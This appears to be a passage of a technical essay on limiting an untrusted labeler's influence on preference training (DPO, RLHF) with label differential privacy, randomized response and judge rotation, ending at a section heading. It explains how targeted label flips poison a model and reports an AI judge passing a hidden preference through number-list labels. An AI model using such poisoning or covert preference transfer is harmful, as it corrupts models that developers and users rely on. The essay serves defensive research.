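# Label differential privacy, randomized labels and judge rotation as limits on an untrusted labeler

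## Preference labels, untrusted labelers and ways to measure their influence

Preference labels are judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of them and train on them to turn a model that only continues text into one that is more helpful, or more careful with dangerous requests. The labeler may be a paid annotator, an ordinary user or another AI model, which researchers call a judge. Each label provides only one bit of information, which identifies the preferred response.

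A labeler with enough of those bits can still steer the model, and the text of the responses may not reveal it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge instructed to love one animal passed some of that preference to another model by labeling only lists of numbers.

Privacy researchers use randomized response, which flips some labels at random, and other training methods with label differential privacy to protect labelers from anyone who inspects the trained model. These methods, or the simpler ones of label smoothing and judge rotation, might also protect the model from an untrusted labeler by limiting how much one labeler can change it. Whether they do depends on how training turns a label into a change in the model. It also depends on how we define the labeler's influence, which we can do in at least four ways.

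### From a labeled pair to a policy

Training on preferences usually begins with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. This model is called the reference policy, π_ref. A policy here is a language model seen as a rule that gives every possible response a probability. For each prompt x, the developer samples two responses, and a labeler picks one as the winner, y_w, leaving the other as the loser, y_l.

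In the older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r(x, y). The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into win probabilities:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the labels in the dataset are as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to maximize

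average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and β sets how strong the penalty is.

The developer can skip the reward model altogether, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed. The policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss with no reward model in it. Let

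q = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

This number measures how much more strongly the policy favors the winner over the loser than the reference policy does. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair is

L = −log σ(βq),

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. Before the first step the policy equals the reference policy, so q is 0 and every pair costs log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as q rises.

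DPO is widely used. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, call it a standard method and note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service supports it for the GPT-4.1 models. The effect of a label is also easiest to see in DPO, because it trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

### What one flipped label does

Each training step moves the model's parameters θ a little way against the gradient of the loss. Let v be the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities:

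v = ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x).

A small step along v makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. The reference policy never changes, so the gradient of q is simply v, and the chain rule gives

honest label: ∇L = −β σ(−βq) v.

Now let the labeler name the other response. Winner and loser trade places, q and v both change sign, and the gradient becomes

flipped label: ∇L = +β σ(βq) v.

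Subtract the honest gradient from the flipped one. Because σ(βq) + σ(−βq) = 1, the difference is exactly βv, whatever the value of q.

The total change is constant, but how it splits between removing the honest label's gradient and adding the false label's depends on q. At the start of training q is 0, and the flip turns −0.5βv into +0.5βv, so the false label's gradient is as large as the honest one's would have been. Later, once the policy has learned to favor the better response on this pair, σ(−βq) may be down to 0.1. The flip then turns −0.1βv into +0.9βv, and the false label's gradient is nine times as large as the honest one's. DPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly the policy favors the response the label rejects, so a false label on an easy pair gets close to the maximum weight.

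Jiang and colleagues derive the identity for language models in general and point out that it follows from the algebra of the loss, so it also holds for nonlinear networks. It is harder to use for a large network, because v depends on the current parameters and a flip early in training changes v at every later step. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, therefore work mainly with log-linear policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. For these policies, v is the difference between two feature vectors, so anyone who holds the dataset can compute the effect of every possible flip on the gradient before training starts.

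Yang and colleagues show a similar identity for reward-model training. Flipping a label shifts the gradient of the reward model's loss by the difference between the gradients of the two scores, with no factor of β. The effect on the final policy depends on the reinforcement learning stage that follows (its optimizer, its KL penalty, the shape of the policy), and the identity alone gives no guarantee about that effect.

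If a labeler reverses K labels in a dataset of N, the gradient of the average loss moves by β/N times the sum of the vectors v for those K pairs. The length of that sum depends on the vectors' directions. If a hundred vectors of equal length all point the same way, their sum is a hundred times as long as one of them, but if they are at right angles to each other, it is only ten times as long. The number of flipped labels is therefore a fairly poor measure of a labeler's influence unless one also knows who chose which labels to flip.

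### The untrusted labeler and the honest mistake

Suppose one labeler supplies m of the N labels and may answer those m comparisons in whatever way serves a hidden aim. The labeler knows the training method, including any privacy parameter or smoothing rate, but controls only the labels. The developer picks the prompts and responses, so the labeler cannot plant a trigger phrase in a prompt. An attacker who answers most comparisons honestly is harder to catch, so K, the number of labels the attacker flips, may be far below m.

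The labeler also cannot see the developer's random draws. A labeler who knew in advance which answers the developer would flip would reverse those answers to cancel the flips. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, impose the same condition on their attacker, who knows the full training set, the learning algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the noise the learner draws. In other respects their attacker is stronger than an untrusted labeler, because it can also rewrite inputs and add or delete whole items.

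Honest labelers make mistakes too, and much of the research on "robust" preference training is about those. Suppose each label is wrong with probability p, regardless of what the pair is about. At the first DPO step, every pair has the weight σ(−βq) = 0.5, and the flip identity implies that the average gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor 1 − 2p. With 10% errors it keeps 80% of its length. The model learns the same lesson more slowly. (Real annotators err more on hard pairs than on easy ones, so the shrinkage is not this even in practice.)

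A labeler who chooses which labels to reverse can have much more influence than random error that produces the same number of wrong labels. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 pairs in a dataset bear on one company's reputation, and a labeler receives a random fifth of the dataset. The labeler will see about 40 of those 200 pairs. Reversing those 40 labels corrupts only 0.4% of the dataset but a fifth of the labels that bear on the company's reputation. Random error at a rate of 0.4% would, on average, affect fewer than one of the 200. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) make the same distinction in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They write that existing robust methods mainly address random noise or shifts in the data, while their own bounds must hold for every choice of at most K flipped labels, including the most harmful one.

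### Differential privacy, label privacy and random flips

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomized procedure, here the whole training run. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit of data. The procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

An outcome is the trained model or anything computed from it. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 1% chance under one dataset has at most a 2.7% chance under the other. The δ term is added after the multiplier is applied, so an outcome that is impossible on D′ may occur on D with probability up to δ, and stays impossible if δ = 0. Ma and colleagues therefore get weaker protection against poisoning from (ε, δ) guarantees than from pure ones.

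Ordinary DP protects a whole record, which for preference data means the prompt, both responses and the label. Label DP protects only the label, so the two datasets it compares contain the same prompts and responses and differ in a single label. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) trace label DP to 2011 work by Chaudhuri and Hsu and apply it to preference data in two versions. In the central version, the developer sees the true labels and adds randomness during training. In the local version, a randomizer scrambles each label before the developer sees it. The local version is stricter because nothing the developer does with the scrambled labels can undo the guarantee.

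*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) objects that a guarantee for the label alone protects too little, because prompts and responses may also be sensitive. This objection is serious for a hospital that trains on patients' questions. It matters less when the concern is an untrusted labeler, who has no control over the prompts and responses.

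Label DP has a serious gap when used to limit an untrusted labeler, because it covers one label and the labeler supplies m of them. Labeler-level label DP (papers usually say "user-level") covers all of one labeler's labels at once, but it places much stricter requirements on the training procedure.

The standard tool for label DP is randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. It keeps each binary label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1, it keeps a label 73.1% of the time (2.718/3.718) and flips about 269 of every 1,000 labels. To see why this satisfies label DP for a single label, suppose the scrambled label favors response A. The probability of this is 73.1% if the labeler chose A and 26.9% if the labeler chose B, a ratio of 2.718, or e^ε. Later training steps cannot raise this ratio because they use only the scrambled label.

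Smaller values of ε mean more noise. At ε = 0.1 a label stays unchanged 52.5% of the time, little better than a coin toss, and at ε = 4 it stays unchanged 98.2% of the time. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2021) refines it for tasks with many classes, where prior knowledge can narrow the random draw to the most plausible labels. All of these methods require someone to randomize the labels as prescribed, which a dishonest respondent may not do.

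A developer who knows the flip rate can also debias the loss or the estimate, rescaling it so that the random flips cancel on average. Chowdhury and colleagues design a loss of this kind for reward models. Debiasing restores the weight that both honest and dishonest labels lost to the noise.

The two remaining methods are simpler. Label smoothing trains on soft targets of 1 − α for the chosen response and α for the other, instead of 1 and 0. Judge rotation divides the comparisons among several judges, at random or in turn, so no judge labels them all.

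### Four ways to measure influence

Training is partly random, so the same labels can produce different models. Differential privacy limits how much the labeler's choices can change the probability of any outcome, such as a model that recommends one company's products.

Another measure, the average push on the gradient, is how far the labeler's choices shift the training gradient, averaged over the developer's random draws. With no defense, each flipped label contributes βv for its pair.

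One can also compare the finished products. The KL divergence between the policy trained with the attack, π_atk, and the policy trained without it, π_cln, is for a single prompt

KL(π_atk ‖ π_cln) = Σ π_atk(y|x) · log[π_atk(y|x)/π_cln(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. Averaging over prompts gives one number for the whole model. It is the closest of the four to what users would notice, and the hardest to bound for a real network.

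The crudest measure of influence is whether a given output can change at all. A certificate is a computed guarantee that changing up to K labels cannot move a particular result beyond a stated limit. For example, it can guarantee that response A remains more probable than response B on a certain prompt.

A limit on one measure of a labeler's influence mostly doesn't carry over to the others. PrivDPO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, is an example. It leaves the labels alone and randomizes the weight σ(−βq) that multiplies v in the gradient. At ε = 1 the weight goes up by 0.58 with probability 73.1% and down by 1.58 with probability 26.9%. Had the labeler chosen the other response, the same two gradients would have been possible, with their probabilities swapped. Each label therefore changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.718. But the two adjustments cancel on average,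 by design, which preserves the training signal from dishonest labels as well as honest ones. A flipped label moves the average gradient by the full βv at any ε. This is not a defect for privacy, but it means PrivDPO does not cap the labeler's average influence.

Conversely, limiting each label's push does not guarantee a finite ε. Suppose a developer uses a deterministic training method that shrinks each label's push. Training produces one particular model from the honest labels and usually a slightly different one if a label is flipped. The flip raises the probability of getting exactly the second model from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows, however small the push was.

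A small push also doesn't guarantee a small change in the policy. If β is cut to a tenth of its value, each flip pushes a tenth as hard at any given v. But in DPO the reward gap between two responses equals βq, so the policy needs a q ten times as large to express the same gap. Training may therefore settle farther from the reference policy than it would with the larger β.

For log-linear policies, Yang and colleagues derive a limit on the KL divergence from the gradient. They assume that training stays inside a bounded region and that the loss has a curvature of at least μ along the directions in which training moves. If the gradient with attack and defense differs from the clean gradient by at most Δ throughout the region, the parameters end up at most Δ/μ apart, and the KL divergence is at most ½(Δ/μ)². With Δ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the limit is 0.005, which is tight. With the same Δ and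 μ = 0.001, it is 50, which is too loose to be useful. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues explain that this argument does not extend to neural networks as it stands because the loss is not convex. A gradient of zero at the attacker's target therefore does not show that training will end up there, and a small gradient does not show that it will end up nearby.

Label DP limits how much changes to the labels can shift the odds of training outcomes, but it doesn't limit how much two particular trained models can differ. If the developer adds a lot of noise, even two runs on identical honest labels can produce visibly different models. The KL divergence between one attacked model and one clean model can therefore be large even when label DP holds perfectly.

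Averages can also hide changes to individual outputs. If the clean policy gives response A 51% and response B 49%, and the attacked policy gives them 49% and 51%, the KL divergence on that prompt is only about 0.0008, but the most probable answer has changed. A labeler who cares about a single question can therefore succeed while barely changing an average over ten thousand prompts. A certificate that the most probable answer to that question stays the same would rule out this attack, but it would not cover any other prompt. Even on that prompt, A's probability could fall from 99% to 51% without violating the certificate.

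## What differential privacy proves about one label and about one labeler

Label DP limits how much changing one label can shift the probability of any training outcome. An untrusted labeler can change many labels, and usually aims to raise or lower some quantity, such as how often the trained model recommends a certain product. Ma and colleagues converted the privacy guarantee into a limit on changes to such a quantity.

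### A floor under the attacker's cost

Suppose the attacker assigns a cost C to every model that training might produce. The cost is zero for a model that does exactly what the attacker wants and positive for all others. Training is random, so the attacker can only work on the average cost, J(D), taken over the developer's random draws. If training satisfies ε-DP and the attacker turns the dataset D into D_K by changing K items, then

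J(D_K) ≥ e^(−Kε) · J(D).

If the clean cost was above zero, the attacker can never bring it to zero.

The proof is short. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under its tail probabilities:

J(D) = ∫₀^∞ P(C(M(D)) > a) da.

The definition of DP applies to any set of outcomes, including the set of models for which C exceeds a given level a. So if D₁ differs from D in one item, then P(C(M(D)) > a) is at most e^ε · P(C(M(D₁)) > a). Integrating both sides over a gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D₁). If an attacker changes K items, this bound applies K times, and the factor becomes e^(Kε). Privacy researchers call this property group privacy.

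Ma and colleagues stated the theorem for training methods that protect whole items. The proof uses only the inequality between neighboring datasets, so the theorem also holds under label DP if the attacker changes nothing but labels.

The second half of the theorem covers attackers who measure gains instead of costs. Changing K items can multiply the average gain by at most e^(Kε). Both halves are useful for a yes-or-no goal. Suppose honest labels would produce a model with a hidden preference the attacker wants in 1% of training runs. The second half limits the attacker's chance of success to e^(Kε) times 1%. The first half keeps the chance of failure, which starts at 99%, at or above e^(−Kε) times 99%. At ε = 1, one changed label can raise the chance of success to at most 2.7%, and four can raise it to at most 55%. With five, the limit on gains exceeds 100% and is useless, but the limit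 on costs still keeps the chance of failure at 0.67% or more, so the attacker succeeds in at most 99.3% of runs.

Only the product of K and ε matters, so one table covers all cases. Each entry is the highest chance the attacker can reach.

| K × ε | From a 1% chance under honest labels | From a 50% chance under honest labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 81.6% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 93.2% |
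| 3 | 20.1% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.98% |

Differential privacy is good at keeping rare outcomes rare but much worse at protecting close calls, such as which of two similar products the model tends to favor. As the right-hand column shows, if ε times the number of labels the attacker controls is 1, the attacker can already raise the probability of one outcome from 50% to more than 80%.

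Ma and colleagues also use the theorem to calculate the minimum number of items an attacker must change. Cutting the average cost to a tenth takes at least ln(10)/ε changes, which is 24 at ε = 0.1 and 3 at ε = 1. For a labeler who supplies 1,000 labels at ε = 1 per label, the multiplier is e^1000, which is too large to impose any limit. Jiang and colleagues' PrivDPO has the same weakness because it protects one annotation at a time.

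*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey, calls differential privacy a strong defense against poisoned data because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, and a weak one because it needs added noise and an attacker with restricted powers. For preference labels, the restriction that matters is how many labels the attacker can supply.

### What δ takes away

Many practical training methods satisfy only (ε, δ)-DP. In that case the cost must have a maximum, C̄, and each changed item can subtract a little from the average cost as well as shrink it:

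J(D₁) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(D) − C̄δ).

Applying this K times gives

J(D_K) ≥ e^(−Kε) · (J(D) + s) − s, where s = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1).

Because of the subtraction, the right-hand side reaches zero at a finite K, after which the theorem no longer rules out a perfect attack. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a clean cost of half the maximum, the floor reaches zero at 86 changed labels. The developer loses very little in practice, because even with δ = 0 the floor at 86 labels would be only 0.018% of the clean cost.

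The δ term weakens guarantees more when they concern outcomes that should never happen. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives the general form of group privacy, in which K changes multiply δ by (e^(Kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ten changed labels raise the δ term to 0.13. An outcome that is impossible under honest labels could therefore occur in 13% of runs without violating the guarantee.

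### How close attacks come to the limit

Ma and colleagues tested whether attackers can do as much damage as the theorem allows by attacking two simple private learners, logistic regression and ridge regression. They attacked two versions of each, one that adds a random term to the loss before minimizing it and one that adds noise to the finished parameters. The attack first chooses which items to change, either those where a small change most affects the attacker's objective or those that move most in a trial attack on the whole dataset. It then adjusts the chosen items by gradient descent on the average value of that objective.

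One experiment used data on the spines of 310 orthopedic patients and a learner with ε = 0.1. The attack aimed to make the learner classify a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal. By changing up to 100 records, it pushed the average loss on the false labels below 0.69, the loss from a 50/50 prediction, against both versions. In another experiment, at ε = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines. Attacks that changed fewer records had less effect. On 317 artificial data points, an attack that tried to move the model to chosen parameters scored 3.43 with ten changed points and 1.20 when it could change all of them, where a lower score means a closer match.

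All the attacks left the cost above the theoretical floor. Ma and colleagues offer two explanations: the attacks may be too weak, or the floor may be too low because it doesn't depend on how the particular learner works. The second seems more likely, at least in the wine experiment, where 100 changes at ε = 1 put the floor at e^(−100) of the clean cost. No realistic attack could get near that. An attacker who can change only labels should generally end up even further above the floor.

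Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, also call the bound loose, and their image experiments support this. Their attacker stamped a small patch on some training images of one class and relabeled them as another class, so that the trained model would misclassify images with the patch. Without a defense, this worked on 98.1% of patched test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the model was 91.2% accurate on clean ones. A label DP method that randomizes labels in two stages cut the attack's success to 39% at ε = 1, even with half the class poisoned, but it also cut accuracy to 78%.

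When the attacker poisoned 10% of the class or less, the attack failed completely against both label DP methods that Razmi and colleagues tried, though the methods lowered accuracy by about ten points. In CIFAR-10, 10% of a class is 500 images. At ε = 1, group privacy allows changes to 500 labels to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^500, so the theorem can't explain the failure. Something else about noisy training defeated this attack, and a better one might succeed. Razmi and colleagues left for future work attacks that only flip labels.

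Jagielski and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. They studied DP-SGD, the most common private training method, which caps the length of each example's gradient (clipping) and adds Gaussian noise at every step. Standard patch attacks had almost no effect on it, so the researchers designed poisoned examples that push the model in the direction where clean data varies least, because a small push is easiest to detect there. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on data with up to eight poisoned examples, then measured how well a simple test could tell the two groups apart. If the test does better than a given ε allows, the true ε must be larger.

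The experiment used a small neural network trained on shopping records, with a proven ε of 4, and showed that the true ε was at least 0.46. Across the main tests, most measured values were within a factor of about 12 of the proven ones. This leaves some room for better proofs, but not enough to help with a labeler who has many labels. Even with a proven ε of 0.46, changing ten examples would still give a group multiplier of about 100.

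*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets a tighter bound than group privacy's multiplication by calculating the effect of K changed examples on DP-SGD directly from the shape of the noise. As a simplification, suppose the whole training run amounts to one draw from a bell curve, and each changed example shifts the curve by a tenth of its standard deviation. Ten changes then raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to 9%, and fifty raise it to 99.6%. The protection still weakens with each change, but more slowly than group privacy suggests. The paper also corrects an earlier analysis in which an attacker's influence did not grow with the number of changed examples. Its certificates for image classifiers require training many models to estimate the probabilities, which would take a great deal of compute for a language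 model.

### Protecting a whole labeler with random flips

The direct remedy is labeler-level label DP, which protects all m of a labeler's labels together. At ε = 1 per labeler, the table's row for a product of 1 applies to everything the labeler does, whether they reverse one label or a thousand. The guarantee covers every possible set of answers, so the developer doesn't need to know what honest answers would have been.

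In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) first consider randomized response, which can protect all m of a labeler's labels together if the developer divides the privacy parameter ε by m. Changing one label then changes the probability of any scrambled version of it by at most a factor of e^(ε/m). Because the labels are scrambled independently, the factors for all m labels multiply to at most e^ε.

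Dividing ε across a labeler's m labels adds so much noise that the data become useless. With m = 1,000 and ε = 1, each label gets a privacy budget of 0.001, so randomized response must keep it with probability 0.50025. On average, it keeps 500.25 of the labels and flips 499.75, a surplus of half a label. The number kept has a standard deviation of about 16, which is much larger than that surplus.

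A developer can debias the loss to recover the average signal, and Zhang and colleagues do so, but the noise remains. They measure the damage as estimation error, the distance between the reward model's learned parameters and the true ones. Compared with training on clean labels, their error bound grows by the factor

(e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1),

which is 2.2 for a single label at ε = 1 and about 2,000 for a labeler with 1,000 labels. Error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for a factor of 2,000 would take four million times as much data.

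Allowing a small δ helps somewhat. Random flips rarely all line up in the most revealing way, and a standard result called advanced composition relies on this. If we use the version that Zhang and colleagues use elsewhere in their proofs and set δ = 0.00001, each label could have an ε of about 0.0032. The factor would drop from 2,000 to about 625, but the data would still be close to worthless.

### How AUP-RLHF works

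Zhang and colleagues then propose AUP-RLHF, which adds noise to the training gradients rather than to the labels. If honest labelers each answer m comparisons drawn from the same pool, with the same underlying preferences, their average gradients differ from one another by an amount that shrinks like 1/√m. AUP-RLHF relies on this agreement to hide any one labeler with less noise.

The method trains a reward model. It first divides the labelers into a few groups, each twice as large as the one before, and trains on one group after another, starting each time from the previous result. Within a group, every training step goes as follows:

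1. Draw a random batch of labelers and compute each one's average gradient over all m of that person's labels.
2. Count how many pairs of labelers have average gradients within a distance τ of each other. Add random noise to the count and stop training if agreement is too low.
3. For each labeler, count how many labelers in the batch have gradients within 2τ. Keep the labeler if the count is at least two-thirds of the batch and drop the labeler if it is below half. In between, keep the labeler with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1.
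4. Average the remaining gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to τ divided by the batch size, and update the reward model.

The cutoff in the third step is gradual to protect privacy, so that one labeler's answers only slightly change any other labeler's chance of staying in. With a sharp cutoff, one labeler's answers could decide whether many others stay in.

Unlike PrivDPO, AUP-RLHF also limits how far an untrusted labeler can push training on average. It drops labelers whose gradients are far from the rest, so one labeler adds at most on the order of τ divided by the batch size to a step, even before the noise. The filter won't catch a labeler who answers 980 of 1,000 comparisons honestly and reverses the other 20, because the reversals barely change that labeler's average gradient, so the protection in that case comes from the noise.

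The reward model's privacy guarantee also covers the policy trained with it if the reinforcement learning stage uses only the private reward model and public prompts. Processing a private result without using the labels again cannot weaken the guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* relies on this fact and applies privacy only to the reward model.

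### Error rates and the assumptions behind them

Let d be the number of parameters in the reward model. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error rates in terms of the total number of labels N are:

| Method | Estimation error |
|---|---|
| Randomized response at ε/m per label | d·m/(ε√N) |
| AUP-RLHF | d/√N + d·√(d·m)/(εN) |
| Lower bound for any labeler-level method | d/√N + √(d·m)/(εN) |

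The term d/√N is the error from having a limited number of labels, and it would be there even without privacy. Privacy adds the rest of the error. For a fixed total N, giving each labeler 100 times as many labels multiplies this added error by 100 under randomized response and by 10 under AUP-RLHF.

With 10,000 labelers, 1,000 labels each, a reward model with 1,000 parameters, and ε = 1, the formula gives an error of 316 for randomized response and 0.42 for AUP-RLHF, of which 0.32 is ordinary error. The lower bound is also about 0.32. These figures aren't predictions, because the formula omits constants, but constants are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundred times between the two methods. AUP-RLHF's privacy term is still d times larger than the lower bound's, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the excess to one of their assumptions.

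The result depends on several assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when a developer trains only the last layer of a network. The comparisons must cover every direction in the feature space, so that every part of the reward is measured. All labelers must share one true reward function. This last assumption matters a good deal for alignment because people disagree about what a good answer is. The filter would drop honest labelers with unusual values along with dishonest ones, because it can't distinguish between them.

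If these assumptions fail, accuracy suffers but the privacy proof still holds. That is the right way round for a defense.

The accuracy theorem also needs many labelers. With 1,000 labels each, 1,000 parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it requires about 650 labelers in the smallest group and about 5,200 in total. The number of training steps grows with the square of the number of labels, which is far more than anyone would run. At these settings, the theorem's value of τ also exceeds the largest possible distance between two labelers' gradients, so the filter could never remove anyone. The theorem shows how error scales as the data grows, but it doesn't give practical settings for a dataset of ordinary size.

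### What happened in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF with simpler settings, using a single group of labelers and five passes over the data. They used the language models Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B and trained only the last layer of each reward model. For the task of writing positive movie reviews, 2,500 labelers supplied 10 labels each. For summarizing Reddit posts, 1,800 labelers supplied 50 each. The researchers set ε to 3 or 8 per labeler and δ to 0.00001.

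AUP-RLHF did better than randomized response and two other labeler-level methods on both tasks. In the review task, it earned a higher reward at the same KL divergence from the starting model. For the summaries, GPT-4 compared each trained model's output with that of the model before preference training. At ε = 8, Gemma trained with AUP-RLHF won 63% of these comparisons. At ε = 3, it won 39%, and no private method reached 50% with either model, which means that private preference training made the summaries worse.

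The table of limits shows that at ε = 3, one labeler could raise an outcome's probability from 1% to 20%, or from 50% to 97.5%. At ε = 8, the setting at which training helped, one labeler could raise it from 1% to 99.97%. So in the summary task, the guarantee that did not ruin the model put practically no limit on the labeler. The formal privacy proof covers only ε below 1, and for larger values the researchers rely on standard software to calculate the noise. Larger datasets should improve the trade-off, because in the error formula the error added by privacy shrinks as 1/N, while ordinary error shrinks only as 1/√N.

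Zhang and colleagues also compare the noise AUP-RLHF needs with that of User-wise DP-SGD, a simpler method that clips each labeler's average gradient to a fixed length. For the summaries, with 50 labels per labeler, AUP-RLHF needed noise of 0.19 at ε = 8, against 0.75 for the simpler method. At ε = 1, the strictest setting and the one that would restrain a hostile labeler most, AUP-RLHF needed 2.43 and the simpler method 2.40, so the filter did not reduce the noise.

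None of these experiments included a hostile labeler. They measure how much quality is lost under the guarantee, so the only evidence that it limits a labeler's influence is the proof. More experiments have tested how much quality is lost when the protected unit is a single label, and their results are less discouraging.

### Several labelers, written responses and repeated training

Labeler-level label DP protects against one labeler. If several collude, group privacy applies with labelers in place of labels, so five colluding labelers at ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 5, and the probability of an outcome can rise from 1% to 99.3%. The developer also has to know who counts as one labeler. Someone who runs fifty annotation accounts has fifty times the ε, and two AI judges built on the same underlying model might share a hidden preference without coordinating.

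Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, worked out how many colluders a guarantee can tolerate. In federated learning, users train copies of a model on their own devices and send updates to a server, which clips them and adds noise. Xie and colleagues extend the floor of Ma and colleagues to k hostile users. They also derive a guarantee for single predictions. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) associates differential privacy with guarantees for global measures such as accuracy, but Xie and colleagues show that it can protect an individual answer too. If the model's average confidence is p_A in its top answer and p_B in the runner-up, and δ = 0, the top answer stays the same as long as

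k < ln(p_A/p_B)/(2ε).

With 80% confidence in the top answer and 5% in the runner-up, the guarantee holds against one hostile user at ε = 1 and 13 at ε = 0.1. These confidences are averages over many possible training runs, but a developer normally releases a single model, whose answer may differ from the average one. In the reported experiments, stronger privacy always raised the lower bound on the attacker's cost, but it did not always protect more predictions, because too much noise left the model with little confidence in any answer.

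The same arithmetic creates a problem for developers who use only a few AI judges. Suppose three judges label the whole dataset and training satisfies labeler-level label DP at ε = 0.1. Reversing every label would change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.3, or 1.35. A training method that reacts so weakly to a complete reversal of its labels has learned almost nothing from them. Strict protection for each labeler therefore works only when there are many labelers. Splitting the work among more judges also reduces m for each of them, so any guarantee for a single label implies a stronger guarantee for each judge.

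Label DP also assumes that the labeler has no influence over the text. A labeler who writes some of the responses, or an AI model that generates responses and then judges them, can change data that the guarantee treats as fixed. The user-level guarantee of Xie and colleagues covers this case because it allows for hostile users who alter all of their data and even the updates they send, but it has to hide more than labels.

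The labeler can also influence the text indirectly. Many developers train a policy, sample new responses from it and then collect another batch of labels, so a labeler's first batch helps shape the responses in the second. A guarantee for the second round alone doesn't cover this influence because it treats those responses as public and fixed. If the first round was also private, the developer can add the two values of ε to bound the labeler's total influence, but this bound gets looser with every round.

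Training again on the same labels also increases ε. The ε of AUP-RLHF covers all the steps of one run, but a second run with fresh noise reveals and transmits a little more of each labeler's answers. If a developer tries ten settings at ε = 1 each and keeps the best model, simple addition guarantees only ε = 10 per labeler. With randomized response, the developer scrambles the labels once and discards the originals, so training on the scrambled labels any number of times doesn't increase ε.

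## What randomized response proves, and why it matters who flips the labels

Randomized response began as a way to ask people embarrassing questions. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) describes a survey in which each interviewee spins a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. The spinner points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise, and the interviewee says only whether it points to their own group. In an equivalent version, the interviewee makes a statement that is true with probability p. Developers apply this second version to preference labels.

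The interviewer never learns who belongs to which group but can still estimate the size of each. If the spinner lands on A 75% of the time and 60% of people say yes, the estimated share of group A is (0.60 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25), or 70%. Dividing by 0.50 debiases the estimate but also magnifies the noise. Warner calculated that, for an evenly split population, about 400 interviews with this spinner would be as precise as 100 truthful direct answers.

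Warner assumed that people report the spinner's result truthfully. This is reasonable for someone who wants to hide an embarrassing fact, because the spinner already hides it, but much less reasonable for someone who wants to change the survey's result.

Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa, in *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques*, give the example of a political poll. A supporter of one candidate may ignore the coin and name that candidate every time. Honest opponents sometimes name the candidate too, because of how the coin landed, so nobody can prove that the supporter cheated. With the 75% spinner, the debiased estimate counts each "yes" as 1.5 people and each "no" as −0.5. An honest supporter says yes three times out of four and so counts as one person on average, while a supporter who always says yes counts as 1.5.

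### One attack in three settings

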